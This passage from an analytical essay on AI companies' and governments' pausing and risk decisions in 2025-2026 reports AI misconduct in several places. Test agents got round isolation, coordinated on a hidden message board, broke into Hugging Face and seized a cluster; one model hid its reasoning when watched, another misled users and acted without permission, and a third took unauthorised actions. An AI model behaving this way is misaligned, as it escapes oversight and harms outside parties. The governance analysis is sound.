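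Anthropic had also hoped that when a model crossed a threshold, the evidence would persuade other developers and governments to act, but the evidence was ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but the results did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic then supported a long laboratory trial. The results were still ambiguous, and such trials take so long that stronger models exist by the time they end. A company that stopped development because of this evidence might not persuade any others to do the same.

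Anthropic argues that if only careful companies stopped development, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful ones would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Jared Kaplan, one of its founders, told *Time* in February that nobody would benefit if Anthropic stopped training models while its competitors pressed ahead. On this view, a modest promise that the company can keep is better than an ambitious one it would have to break or reinterpret.

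Critics object that Anthropic dropped the promise before keeping it had required much sacrifice. Anthropic says it restructured the policy before reaching the higher levels, where the old rule would have been most demanding. A promise to pause is meant to restrain a company when stopping would require a large sacrifice, so a promise that lapses under competition fails when it matters most. Mowshowitz's description of the new policy as a plan rather than a set of commitments points to another problem, which is that employees, customers and governments who relied on the old promise have reason to trust the next one less. Anthropic's rivals have the same reason for doubt, and in the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, a promise must be credible to slow rivals down.

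On 18 November 2026 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". The signatories accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the February decision to drop the promise. More than 1,000 people had signed by 24 November, including safety researchers and people who want AI to advance faster. The statement shows widespread distrust of the company, but the number of signatures does not settle whether Anthropic could have kept its promise.

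The companies' actions since then give each side some support. OpenAI's pause in August followed a threshold that applied regardless of what its rivals did. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) calls it the first time the company had paused parts of its development over safety. A rule that does not depend on competitors can therefore restrain a company in a close race, at least briefly. Anthropic delayed a training run in November although its policy did not require it to, so dropping the promise has not ended its restraint.

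Anthropic's strongest argument is against an open-ended pause, and it does not justify keeping no duty to delay in a close race with a careless competitor. A promise to wait up to six weeks for a missing safeguard, for instance, would have been much easier to keep than a promise to wait indefinitely, and would rarely have let a more dangerous rival take a decisive lead.

### Promises that bind only if others join

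Many people inside the companies would prefer a promise that bound everyone. Fortune (2026) reports that in July 2026 more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to help build the tools to slow AI development if that became necessary. The signatories included Amodei, Kaplan and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. According to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*, they warned that every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, but did not call for a pause.

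OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has moved in the same direction, saying after the attack on Hugging Face that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to prepare (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*, 2026).

The wording of a conditional promise can determine whether companies ever have to stop. Two companies that each promise to stop *after* the other has stopped can both keep their word and continue forever. If each instead promises to stop at an agreed limit *provided that* the other has accepted the same limit, both have to stop when they reach it. An older scheme, *Coordinated Pausing*, applies this idea to dangerous capabilities. When one developer's model fails a safety test, that developer pauses the relevant work and the others, once notified, pause theirs. They resume only after analysing the danger and meeting certain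 safety thresholds. In one version the pauses are voluntary and depend on public pressure. In others the developers agree in advance to pause, or have a single auditor test all their models.

On 22 November Pachocki proposed a limit of this kind. Developers would agree on a measure of progress and a first limit, which none of them would cross until researchers had reached a concrete milestone in understanding and monitoring AI, such as a successor to current methods of monitoring a model's written reasoning. In his September essay *An Alien Mind*, he had called for stronger safeguards and international coordination. *Pacing consensus* (Sloan, 2026) quotes his hope at the time that voluntary slowdowns would become common until developers had established "shared safety bars".

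Pachocki would base the limit partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. A model reads text in small pieces called tokens and assigns a probability to each possible next one. If *p*ᵢ is the probability it gave to the token that actually came next, then over *N* tokens:

log-perplexity = −(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ

A lower log-perplexity means better prediction. At 0.76, the model gives the correct token a probability of about 47% on average (a geometric average), and at 0.70 about 50%. Although this difference is small, Pachocki reports that OpenAI's models began to produce groundbreaking mathematics at about 0.76, and he expects further transformative abilities between 0.68 and 0.70. He does not know what those abilities will be, which is a reason to set the limit before any model reaches that range.

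Companies' scores are hard to compare when their models divide text into tokens differently. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models use more tokens per word. If two equally good models give a passage the same probability, with a total log loss of 76, the one that divides it into 100 tokens has a log-perplexity of 0.76, while the one that uses 130 scores 0.58 and appears to be far beyond the limit. Dividing the total log loss by the text's length in bytes instead, as Microsoft's Mustafa Suleyman suggests, removes the discrepancy. Microsoft has already published a score of 0.819 for its own model, using OpenAI's test text and the same system of tokens.

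Mint's *Explained* lists several weaknesses that Pachocki acknowledges. The most serious is that perplexity reflects only pretraining, the first stage of training, and misses the gains from learning to reason afterwards. Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, notes that OpenAI's scores barely improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. A limit on perplexity alone would have allowed nearly all of that progress.

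A company could also cheat by worsening its model's perplexity on purpose. In a comment on Davidmanheim's post, Zach Stein-Perlman argues that a developer could probably do this with little effect on the abilities it cares about. Published scores would therefore not be enough. An inspector would have to test the actual base model on text chosen by someone else, compare the result with other measures of ability, and repeat the tests after later training. The inspector would also need records of the company's computing use, to check that it wasn't training a second model elsewhere. METR's access at Anthropic is the most open arrangement so far, but it excludes details of how the company builds its models, so it too would probably have to expand.

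The proposal has no first limit or starting date, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. International Business Times' *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026) adds that the proposal does not specify how to measure the milestone or who would verify it. Altman has endorsed the proposal, but Anthropic had not published comparable figures when Mowshowitz wrote. Mowshowitz suspects that securities law makes publishing them difficult until 14 December, when restrictions connected with Anthropic's share listing end. He also quotes the listing document, where Anthropic tells investors that Amodei's call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines".

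Even with inspectors, and with antitrust law permitting such an agreement, the companies would need to decide when to resume. Stein-Perlman doubts that researchers will soon be able to show convincingly that it is safe to do so. He also warns that companies would keep discovering better training methods during the pause, so anyone who stole those methods could advance quickly and end the agreement. He would prefer to limit the computing power companies use, or to require a delay between building a model and using it, because either rule would slow research without anyone having to identify exactly when a model becomes too dangerous.

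## Releasing, delaying or continuing under a deadline

AI companies have no common limit on acceptable risk yet, so each has had to decide alone when to stop and when to continue. Between the spring of 2025 and the end of 2026, OpenAI went from cutting its testing time to cancelling a finished model, while Anthropic held back one model and postponed the training of another. For most of these decisions, the only information about how long the delay lasted and what the company lost by it comes from the company itself.

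### Short tests and a withheld model

In April 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers only days to look for dangers in its newest models. Testers of GPT-4, released two years earlier, had worked for months, and one said that some of its dangerous abilities were found only after two months. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests more efficient. Within a week of the article, it published the framework with its competitor clause and, a day later, released o3, the model in question. OpenAI kept to its schedule and so had weaker evidence about the model's safety. Automated tests can check for known dangers in a few days, but they are a poor substitute for two months of people trying things that nobody had put on a list.

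Anthropic, by contrast, kept its Mythos model from the public in 2026 because it was unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software. According to eido-askayo (2026), in *Anthropic’s Series H and Draft S-1 Point to a Bigger Shift*, the internet company Cloudflare tried the model on more than 50 code repositories and decided that it was a different class of tool from earlier coding assistants. Anthropic let selected organisations use Mythos to repair their own systems, and on 2 June it extended the programme to about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and health care.

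Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. Outsiders could see from April that the model was not on general sale, but they have only Amodei's word for the February start and the size of the lead. The delay gave defenders a head start, but its last two months probably protected people less than the first two because GPT-5.5, which was nearly as strong at cyberattacks, was public from April.

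By mid-June, the argument had shifted to withdrawing models from people who already had them. The US government had flagged Mythos and its more restricted counterpart, Fable, as dangerous because of a flaw. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic called the vulnerabilities minor and said that rival models, including GPT-5.5, could find the same ones without a jailbreak. Dozens of security executives signed a letter describing the ability as normal in any model built to write secure code.

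Companies use these models to find flaws in their own software, so taking them offline takes a tool away from defenders. A rollback is therefore a new decision about risk, and it leaves some people worse off. The two sides in this dispute disagreed mostly about whether the ability was dangerous when rivals offered it too, so more tests would not have settled it.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The worst known incident of this period came from a test that OpenAI was running to measure risk. The test, ExploitGym, sets a model 898 tasks in which it has to break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. In July 2026 OpenAI ran it on several models, including a research prototype that it never intended to release. It had switched off some safeguards so that the models would show everything they could do. Others were missing for different reasons, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident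 and the road ahead* (2026) explains:

| Safeguard | During the test | Reason | What OpenAI found afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusals and filters for dangerous cyber requests | Reduced or off | To measure the models' full ability | The models used that ability on real companies |
| The instructions and software that surround ChatGPT | Not applied | OpenAI had not extended its product safeguards to all internal tests | They can cut attempts to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold |
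| Automatic monitoring of the models' written reasoning | Not running on this test | OpenAI had concentrated it on training runs and internal coding agents | It would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in |
| Isolation from the internet | On | | The models got round it |

The need to measure the model's full ability justifies reducing its refusals but not leaving out monitoring, because a monitor that only watches does not stop the model from attempting the task. Wider monitoring costs money, as OpenAI now estimates that it takes about a fifth as much computing power as the activity being monitored, and the company had ranked other work as riskier. But by leaving the test unmonitored, OpenAI accepted a risk on behalf of outside businesses that did not know about the test.

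In late May an internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board and agents reaching the internet without permission. When the agents' activity caused an outage on 4 July, the leaders who dealt with it did not know about the message board or understand its significance. They fixed the weaknesses they had found, rebuilt the affected system and let the tests resume. This restart was a second decision to accept the risk, and OpenAI made it without considering the message board, the most important warning sign its staff had seen.

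By 8 July the agents were in contact again and back on the internet. Over the next few days they broke into Hugging Face's servers in search of answers, and obtained passwords and a limited amount of private data. They later took control of one of OpenAI's research clusters. Some agents noticed that this was wrong and declined to join in. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion, and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI knew its models were responsible. OpenAI's alarm went off on 19 July, and staff connected it to the Hugging Face intrusion a day later.

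The attack did not improve the agents' scores. Most of them had already found the right answers by cheating, but wrongly believed that the grading software would require proof of how they had done it. Of the tasks they discussed with each other, 93% came from a group of 198 that none of OpenAI's models had solved. Testers need very hard tasks to measure the upper limit of a model's ability, so they also need to plan for a model that keeps trying when it cannot solve them.

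OpenAI shut down and encrypted the prototype (OpenAI, 2026). It also halted research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or reach the internet, then resumed them one at a time. It made monitoring compulsory for all tests and all trial-and-error training in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools, and began teaching models to stop safely when a task is broken or impossible.

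Outsiders could check this case better than any of the others, partly because the victim was another company, which had published its own account first. METR and Redwood Research investigated the models' behaviour, and the security company CrowdStrike advised on what had happened to the systems.

### Stopping and starting again

OpenAI soon had another reason to slow down. On 7 August it concluded that Astra, an upcoming model not involved in the attack, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. Fortune notes that OpenAI's framework had committed it to pausing at that level. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold for longer. It voluntarily told the White House about the delay, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026). The company reported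 "great cost" to its research but gave no figure.

Security and monitoring improved during the pause, but the pause did not establish that Astra would behave well. Rodriguez (2026) reports in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* that about half the time the model could detect that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not tell whether Astra was safe, but the company released it within weeks of the pause. The attack on Hugging Face had just shown how containment can fail, which weakens any argument from OpenAI that its safeguards would contain a badly behaved model.

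In September OpenAI halted some training again, after an agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and sent questions to a public chatbot. About a week later OpenAI cancelled the October launch of its next model, GPT-6.1 Astra. The model wrote better and needed less help, but it sometimes misled users about what it had done and carried on without asking permission, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. It did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not publicly identify. The company said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026).

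This was a real sacrifice, and it came a day before OpenAI's annual developer conference. OpenAI limited the loss by planning to reuse the underlying model, and it was selling another flagship model by November. Testers had also been unable to vouch for the previous version, so the comparison with it is less reassuring than it sounds.

Anthropic's pause was less visible than OpenAI's. In mid-August the company said it had no plans to release its strongest system, Model 2. It then told Axios that its guardrails prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause like OpenAI's (*OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff*, 2026). About two weeks later it disclosed that it had stopped training unreleased models for several weeks, following two incidents reported in late July. In one, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions during a test by the AI Security Institute. The model continued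 to treat its environment as a simulation even after seeing evidence that it was connected to the real internet.

*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) gives no dates for the pause. If it began soon after the incidents, it was probably under way, or only just over, when Anthropic told Axios that its guardrails were sufficient. Nobody outside the company could have known about the pause at that point. Anthropic used some of the time to cut most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters and to build a system that blocks a model's attempts to escape a test.

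In an essay on 12 September, Amodei called on the whole industry to slow down, but wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Ten days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 to keep up with OpenAI's Astra, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic opens books on AI's explosive growth and staggering costs* (2026). The release was consistent with the essay, which committed Anthropic to only one unilateral step, letting in outside evaluators. Readers who took the headline to mean that Anthropic would release models more slowly misunderstood it.

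### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic disclosed in the filing for its share listing, published on 26 October, that it had delayed pretraining for a new model by more than a month to protect the model's weights from theft. The filing is unusually good evidence about these delays because a false statement to investors can have legal consequences. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the company also warned investors that such pauses could delay revenue and leave it behind its competitors.

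Other parts of the filing show why a delay is expensive. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of the latest quarter's revenue, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks* reports that an earlier draft said the company needed a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models to stay competitive. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz concludes that the company was telling investors it would not limit the pace of frontier development alone, and was playing down how much it would pay for safety.

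On 30 November, eleven days after the shares began trading, Amodei announced that Anthropic would not begin pretraining its next model until January. The company had planned to start in November, so the delay was six weeks or more. No incident had prompted the delay. Mathur, in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*, reports that the company was moving more than 100 additional employees to safety and security work and had set up restricted clusters for its most sensitive models. It had also fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, Anthropic also stopped general release of new advanced models, and Amodei called the delays costly.

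Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a newly trained frontier model for research that makes later models more capable. Work on safety, security and alignment is exempt. Amodei calls this an experiment.

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date, and nobody outside will see when training starts. It treats the delay in the October filing and the one in the essay as the same event, presented to investors as a risk and to the public as leadership. The timing fits that reading, and the filing's wording makes it likely that Anthropic did move something. But the filing cannot show when the company would have been ready to train anyway. METR's team inside Anthropic might find out, within the limits of its access. Mowshowitz thinks companies already give such evaluators less access than they promised.

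The 14-day rule is even harder to check. An engineer who uses a new model to find bugs in training code may be making the next model safer, more capable or both, and Anthropic decides how to classify that work. Tech Trenches points out that Amodei does not say in his essay that anyone will verify the wait or publish a record of how staff used the model.

### What six weeks buys

Amodei calls six weeks substantial because the leading American companies are often only a few months apart and Chinese models are usually six to twelve months behind. Six weeks is nearly half of a three-month lead and between an eighth and a quarter of China's lag.

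Researchers at the AI Futures Project reached a very different figure. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. The estimate is low because Anthropic delayed one training run but continued its research. During the delay, staff and existing models can keep improving the methods the run will use, so the company recovers much of the lost time once the run starts. For example, if progress towards dangerous capabilities continued at 94% of its normal speed for 42 days, the company would lose about two and a half days.

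Amodei measures how much of its lead the company puts at risk, while Lifland measures how much later the danger arrives. Both figures could be right, but the lower one weakens the claim of sacrifice, because if Anthropic's abilities barely fall behind, its lead in ability barely shrinks. The main sacrifice would be commercial, since customers may have to wait six weeks longer for a model built on the new run.

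Lifland found that the 14-day rule would do more, if Anthropic kept to it throughout the period of rapid automation. He also estimated the effect of the 60- to 90-day wait that Amodei wants the law to require:

| Waiting period before a new model can help build the next | Delay to AI that fully automates AI research | Delay to AI that can do nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
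| 60 to 90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5 to 5 months |

A two-week wait can achieve more than a six-week one because it applies again with each new model. Researchers always work with slightly older AI, so they build the next model more slowly, and that model has to wait too. The estimates for the longer wait are generous because they assume that companies apply it to every small improvement from January 2027. A company that applied the wait only to major new models would gain less.

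These results come from a model of AI progress and depend on how quickly its builders expect AI to take over research. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all predict that AI able to replace the best human researchers will probably arrive in 2027, partly because of METR's findings at Anthropic. If large training runs matter more than their model assumes, postponing one would gain more time.

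A delay is also useful because of the work people can do during it. A thief who copies a model's weights has them permanently, so securing the cluster is far more useful before the training run than after it. Anthropic's six-week delay could therefore reduce the risk of theft considerably without postponing any capability. This is a good argument for delaying to finish specific security work, but a much weaker one for delaying to work on alignment, because nobody knows how much alignment work is enough.

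Amodei set a higher standard in September, writing that "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. Gaining one year would take between 120 and 180 delays of two or three days each. Lifland thinks even a year or two would be too little, and that making the risk very small requires many years and an agreement with China. He wants companies to stop AI research as soon as possible while governments negotiate. In his November essay, Amodei calls a pause "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might build AI first and because he believes companies can build it safely. They disagree mainly about how hard the remaining problems are, and a better estimate of the six-week delay would not resolve that.

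### Pressure from staff

In the July 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier", staff at frontier AI labs asked for the tools to slow AI development, but not for a slowdown. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, points out that people could therefore sign it even if they thought it was too early to act, which helps explain why so many did. OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed it within hours.

A letter puts little pressure on an employer that endorses it. The signatories ask the government to solve a problem that they say no company can solve alone, which also gives each company an explanation for carrying on. Nolan reports that some people in the industry nevertheless saw the August pauses as a direct result of the letter. That is hard to establish, because the letter appeared in the same weeks as the incidents at both companies, and OpenAI's framework called for a pause at the Critical threshold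 anyway.

Staff probably have more influence when they object to a particular model than when they petition about the whole industry, because researchers with test results can give an executive a specific reason to stop. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra after its researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. Steven Adler, who used to work at OpenAI, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step, but that the field needs "predictable, verifiable pacing" instead of case-by-case decisions.

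### Reopening an accepted risk

People accept a risk based on what they know at the time, so the decision should come with a list of events that would force someone to make it again, written before anyone has a reason to ignore them. OpenAI's rule for its most serious monitoring alerts works this way. Staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. In early July, before this rule existed, the tests resumed because nobody in charge knew of a reason to keep them stopped.

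False alarms will waste expensive computing time, so staff may be tempted to make the monitor less sensitive. OpenAI has also promised clearer rules on who can stop a run and who can approve its restart. The two should be different people if possible, because a researcher whose project is waiting has an interest in restarting the run.

Companies have been much vaguer about what would end their longer pauses. OpenAI planned to delay its largest run until it had "more evidence of alignment", and Anthropic will begin training when it considers its own safeguards ready. An outsider can't tell from either phrase what result would justify another month of delay. The safety thresholds proposed in *Coordinated Pausing* would at least give outsiders something to check.

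Incident reports can also reopen a decision, but only if they arrive in time. Google disclosed on 18 September, after an inquiry from *The Wall Street Journal*, that Gemini had broken into three companies during a test in May. For four months, nobody outside Google could consider those break-ins when judging its models. Anthropic's October filing described tests in which four models had reached real computer systems, in sessions of 10 to 34 hours, because a testing partner had left the internet connected. With a reporting deadline, such disclosures would depend less on journalists and share listings.

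A company that discovers a problem with a model can withdraw it if the model runs on the company's own computers, as OpenAI did with its prototype. Withdrawal becomes harder as more customers rely on the model, so it helps to test the procedure while there are few of them. Releasing a model in stages, as Anthropic did with Mythos, keeps withdrawal easy for longer.

Temporary exceptions are easy to miss because each one looks reasonable when a company makes it. One warning sign is a rule that changes shortly before it would have blocked something. Anthropic relaxed a security requirement about eight days before a release. In *Ryan Greenblatt's Shortform*, Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at Redwood Research, asked what had triggered the change and how many employees the new standard covered. He argued that outsiders need far more visibility before they trust such policies. OpenAI began rewriting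 its framework soon after Astra may have reached the framework's highest threshold. The new version could well be stricter, but checking this requires a line-by-line comparison with the old one.

Another sign is an end date that keeps moving although nobody has learned anything new. Suppose the building firm opens a platform for one week with a section of guardrail missing, and nobody falls. The manager will find a second week easier to approve, and by the tenth week the crew may no longer see the gap as an exception. Sociologists call this the normalisation of deviance. The firm can guard against it by recording who approved the gap, giving the approval an expiry date, and closing the platform on that date unless someone accepts the risk again in writing.

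## How governments accept AI risk while competing with each other

Governments accept AI risk through what they allow companies to do, through what they build or buy, and by refusing to slow their own side. A city would accept risk in the same ways if the building firm left a gap in a guardrail above a public street. The city could let the platform open, hire the firm to repair the town hall, or decline to tighten its rules because builders in the next city would then finish sooner.

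Most safety laws regulate only companies. The EU's AI Act does not apply to AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. California's SB 53 excludes lawful federal activity from its definition of catastrophic risk and does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a federal contract. An agency that buys a model for such work therefore has to judge the residual risk itself, even though it wants the model and may fear that a foreign army already has one.

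### Who can stop a release

No American developer needs a licence to release a frontier model. The state laws oblige large developers to publish safety rules and follow them, while the EU can order a model off its market:

| Law | Can an authority stop a release? | Grounds for action | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, in force since January 2026 | No | The company breaks its own framework, misleads the public, or fails to publish a required document or report an incident | $1 million per violation |
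| New York RAISE Act, in force from January 2027 | No | Much the same as in California | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Yes, within the EU | The company breaks the Act, or an evaluation raises serious concern about a systemic risk | 3% of worldwide yearly turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's SB 53, reproduced in full in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to describe how they set capability thresholds, choose safeguards, and review both before they release a model or use it extensively themselves. The law defines a catastrophe but lets each company decide what probability of one is acceptable. Only the Attorney General can sue for the penalty, which is capped at $1 million per violation, an amount that a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue would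 earn in under eleven minutes.

SB 53 gives companies a reason to promise less, because the state can penalise a company for breaking a strict promise but not for making a weak one. Anthropic has written a compliance framework for SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. Mowshowitz worries that companies will submit one document for the law and use another for their real decisions. The law also lets a company change its framework and publish the new version, with reasons, up to 30 days later. If OpenAI loosened its safeguards under its competitor clause, it would presumably be following its framework and so complying with the law.

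SB 53 is stricter about marginal risk than the companies are. A developer may ignore the danger from information that the public can already find in much the same form, but only if the source is not a foundation model, the general-purpose kind these companies build. A developer therefore still has to consider the danger from information that a rival's model already provides. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of their models. Those summaries are exempt from public records requests, so outsiders cannot judge them.

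Developers must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, but the definition is narrow. Loss of control counts only if it kills or injures someone. A model's deception of its developer counts only if it materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to produce it. A company could argue that an incident like the July attack on Hugging Face met neither condition.

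New York came closer to setting a limit. Its legislature's 2025 bill prohibited large developers from deploying models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, as Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act* explains. "Unreasonable" is vague, but a court could have ruled on it. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after negotiating changes, and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* then repealed and replaced the original article. The final version has no such ban. The state also cut the maximum fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely*.

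New York's law is still stricter than California's in places. Companies must report an incident within 72 hours, and a new office in the Department of Financial Services can write additional reporting rules, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028. An auditor could find that a company broke its own rules, but the company may have released several more models by then.

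The European Commission has much stronger powers, which took effect in August 2026. Under Article 93 of the AI Act, it can require more safeguards when an evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk (a large-scale danger from the most capable models). It can also restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The maximum fine for the company with $50 billion in revenue would be $1.5 billion.

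The European Commission does not approve AI models in advance, so a model could be on sale for months before officials finish evaluating it. A developer can also avoid a Commission order by keeping its model out of Europe, although a cyberattack or engineered disease that the model helped create could still spread there. The EU AI Act does not specify how much risk is acceptable, and its Code of Practice largely leaves that decision to the developer.

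### The White House Accord

The US federal government has relied on promises from AI companies. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI). According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, each company should monitor its models during training and use, have an internal team check the monitoring, hire an outside auditor to check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge of fixing any problems found. The Accord creates no legal duties, but Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves.

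*White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines the companies accepted in December. By 31 December, each company is to form its safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum standards for those controls, and it will "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance. There is no deadline for the auditors' findings.

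The companies also write the minimum standards. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord has no common auditor or single testing method, so two companies could both keep their commitments while their auditors check quite different things. The most specific goal is that models should not get into computer systems in unexpected ways, as The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* reports. Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had all disclosed incidents of roughly this kind before they signed.

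The Accord has some advantages over the state laws. It covers training as well as release, and the government took only about two months to get six large companies to agree on dates, far less time than Congress would have needed to pass a law. California may also have accidentally given the promises some legal force, because SB 53 prohibits materially misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk. A company that falsely announced that it had met the Accord's safety standards might therefore break state law, although a company that openly abandoned the Accord would face no penalty.

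### Testing before release

Governments can learn more about a model by testing it themselves. The US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests models before release for companies that agree to it. In June 2026 Trump ordered officials to set up a voluntary system for reviewing frontier models, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026). A company in a hurry can decline a voluntary review or release its model despite a bad result.

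OpenAI proposed making the tests mandatory that same month. Khan (2026), in *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*, went through the proposal line by line and found that it gave CAISI no power to block a release. If CAISI missed its deadline, the company could release the model anyway.

Suppose CAISI has one team that needs 20 days to test a model, and a company may release its model 30 days after submitting it. Three companies submit models on days 0, 5 and 10. The team finishes the first on day 20, the second on day 40 and the third on day 60. The second company could release on day 35, and the third on day 40, before the team had started testing its model. Such a queue is realistic, because the American flagship releases in November were just as close together. As Khan observes, the rule is only as strong as CAISI's capacity. A government could weaken the rule by cutting the agency's budget,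 without changing the text.

The deadline protects companies from an agency that is slow or delays a model for political reasons, and delaying a medical tool can also cause deaths. But the proposal puts all the risk of a late test on the public. A fairer rule might let CAISI extend the deadline when early test results are worrying, and require it to publish its reasons.

Anthropic took the opposite position eight days later. Its proposal, modelled on the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), would let the government block or reverse a release. In an essay published with the proposal, Amodei called for mandatory tests for cyber and biological risks, loss of control and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The power to block a release does not guarantee good judgement, since the FAA approved the Boeing 737 MAX.

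Either system would need tests that do not yet exist. Khan notes that researchers have no agreed way to measure loss of control or AI that improves itself. He also notes that OpenAI wants CAISI to develop the methods with the companies it will test. OpenAI also wants federal law to replace the state laws. If Congress did this before CAISI's methods were ready, the state rules would disappear before the federal ones could work. Khan suggests that the government could run the assessments itself instead of waiting for a market of private auditors, since there are only about five frontier developers.

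### Why neither government wants to slow down

Trump argues that whoever wins AI wins the larger contest between the United States and China. *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes his view that light regulation protects America's lead. *Trump Says the Only AI Guardrail Needed Is 'A Strong and Smart President'* (Chitwood, 2026) reports his answer to developers who asked for more caution, and a similar warning from House Speaker Mike Johnson about losing to China. Trump has also called fears of an AI takeover a hoax and suggested that people who spread them may be helping Beijing.

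The United States has serious reasons not to pause AI development for long on its own. A country with much stronger AI might gain a lasting military advantage, American rules would not bind Chinese companies, and Washington could not easily check whether China had slowed down in return. But these reasons hardly apply to a safety test that takes a few weeks when the United States leads by several months.

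Beijing was equally unwelcoming when American executives called for a slowdown in September. Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only disrupt process of global AI governance* (2026) quotes the Foreign Ministry's reply that fear-mongering and "vicious competition" serve nobody. Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that the state-backed *Global Times* said Amodei's real aim was to hold back Chinese AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given it some grounds for this view, since his plan called for cooperating with China on safety while keeping American controls on chip exports. A Chinese official could reasonably read this as a request that China slow down and remain behind the United States.

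The *Global Times* also argued that shutting China out would make a loss of control more likely. China's internet regulator evidently takes that danger seriously. In its updated safety framework, it warns of larger and more sophisticated AI cyberattacks and stresses the need to watch whether the technology is moving beyond human control. The two governments therefore share some fears, but each suspects that the other's supporters talk about safety to gain an advantage.

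The United States and China have taken one small step toward cooperation. In September, the White House moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomed. A hotline could stop one country from mistaking an escaped model for a deliberate attack. Neither government would learn from it how fast the other is developing AI, which they would need to know before slowing down together.

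### Bills to pace, pause or ban

In his November essay, Amodei proposed five principles for American legislation, which Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* describes in some detail:

1. Frontier developers would assess the risks each time they started to train a new frontier model or use one internally, and would report serious incidents.
2. Government agencies or licensed testers would examine models, and regulators could block training, internal use or release if the risk was unacceptable.
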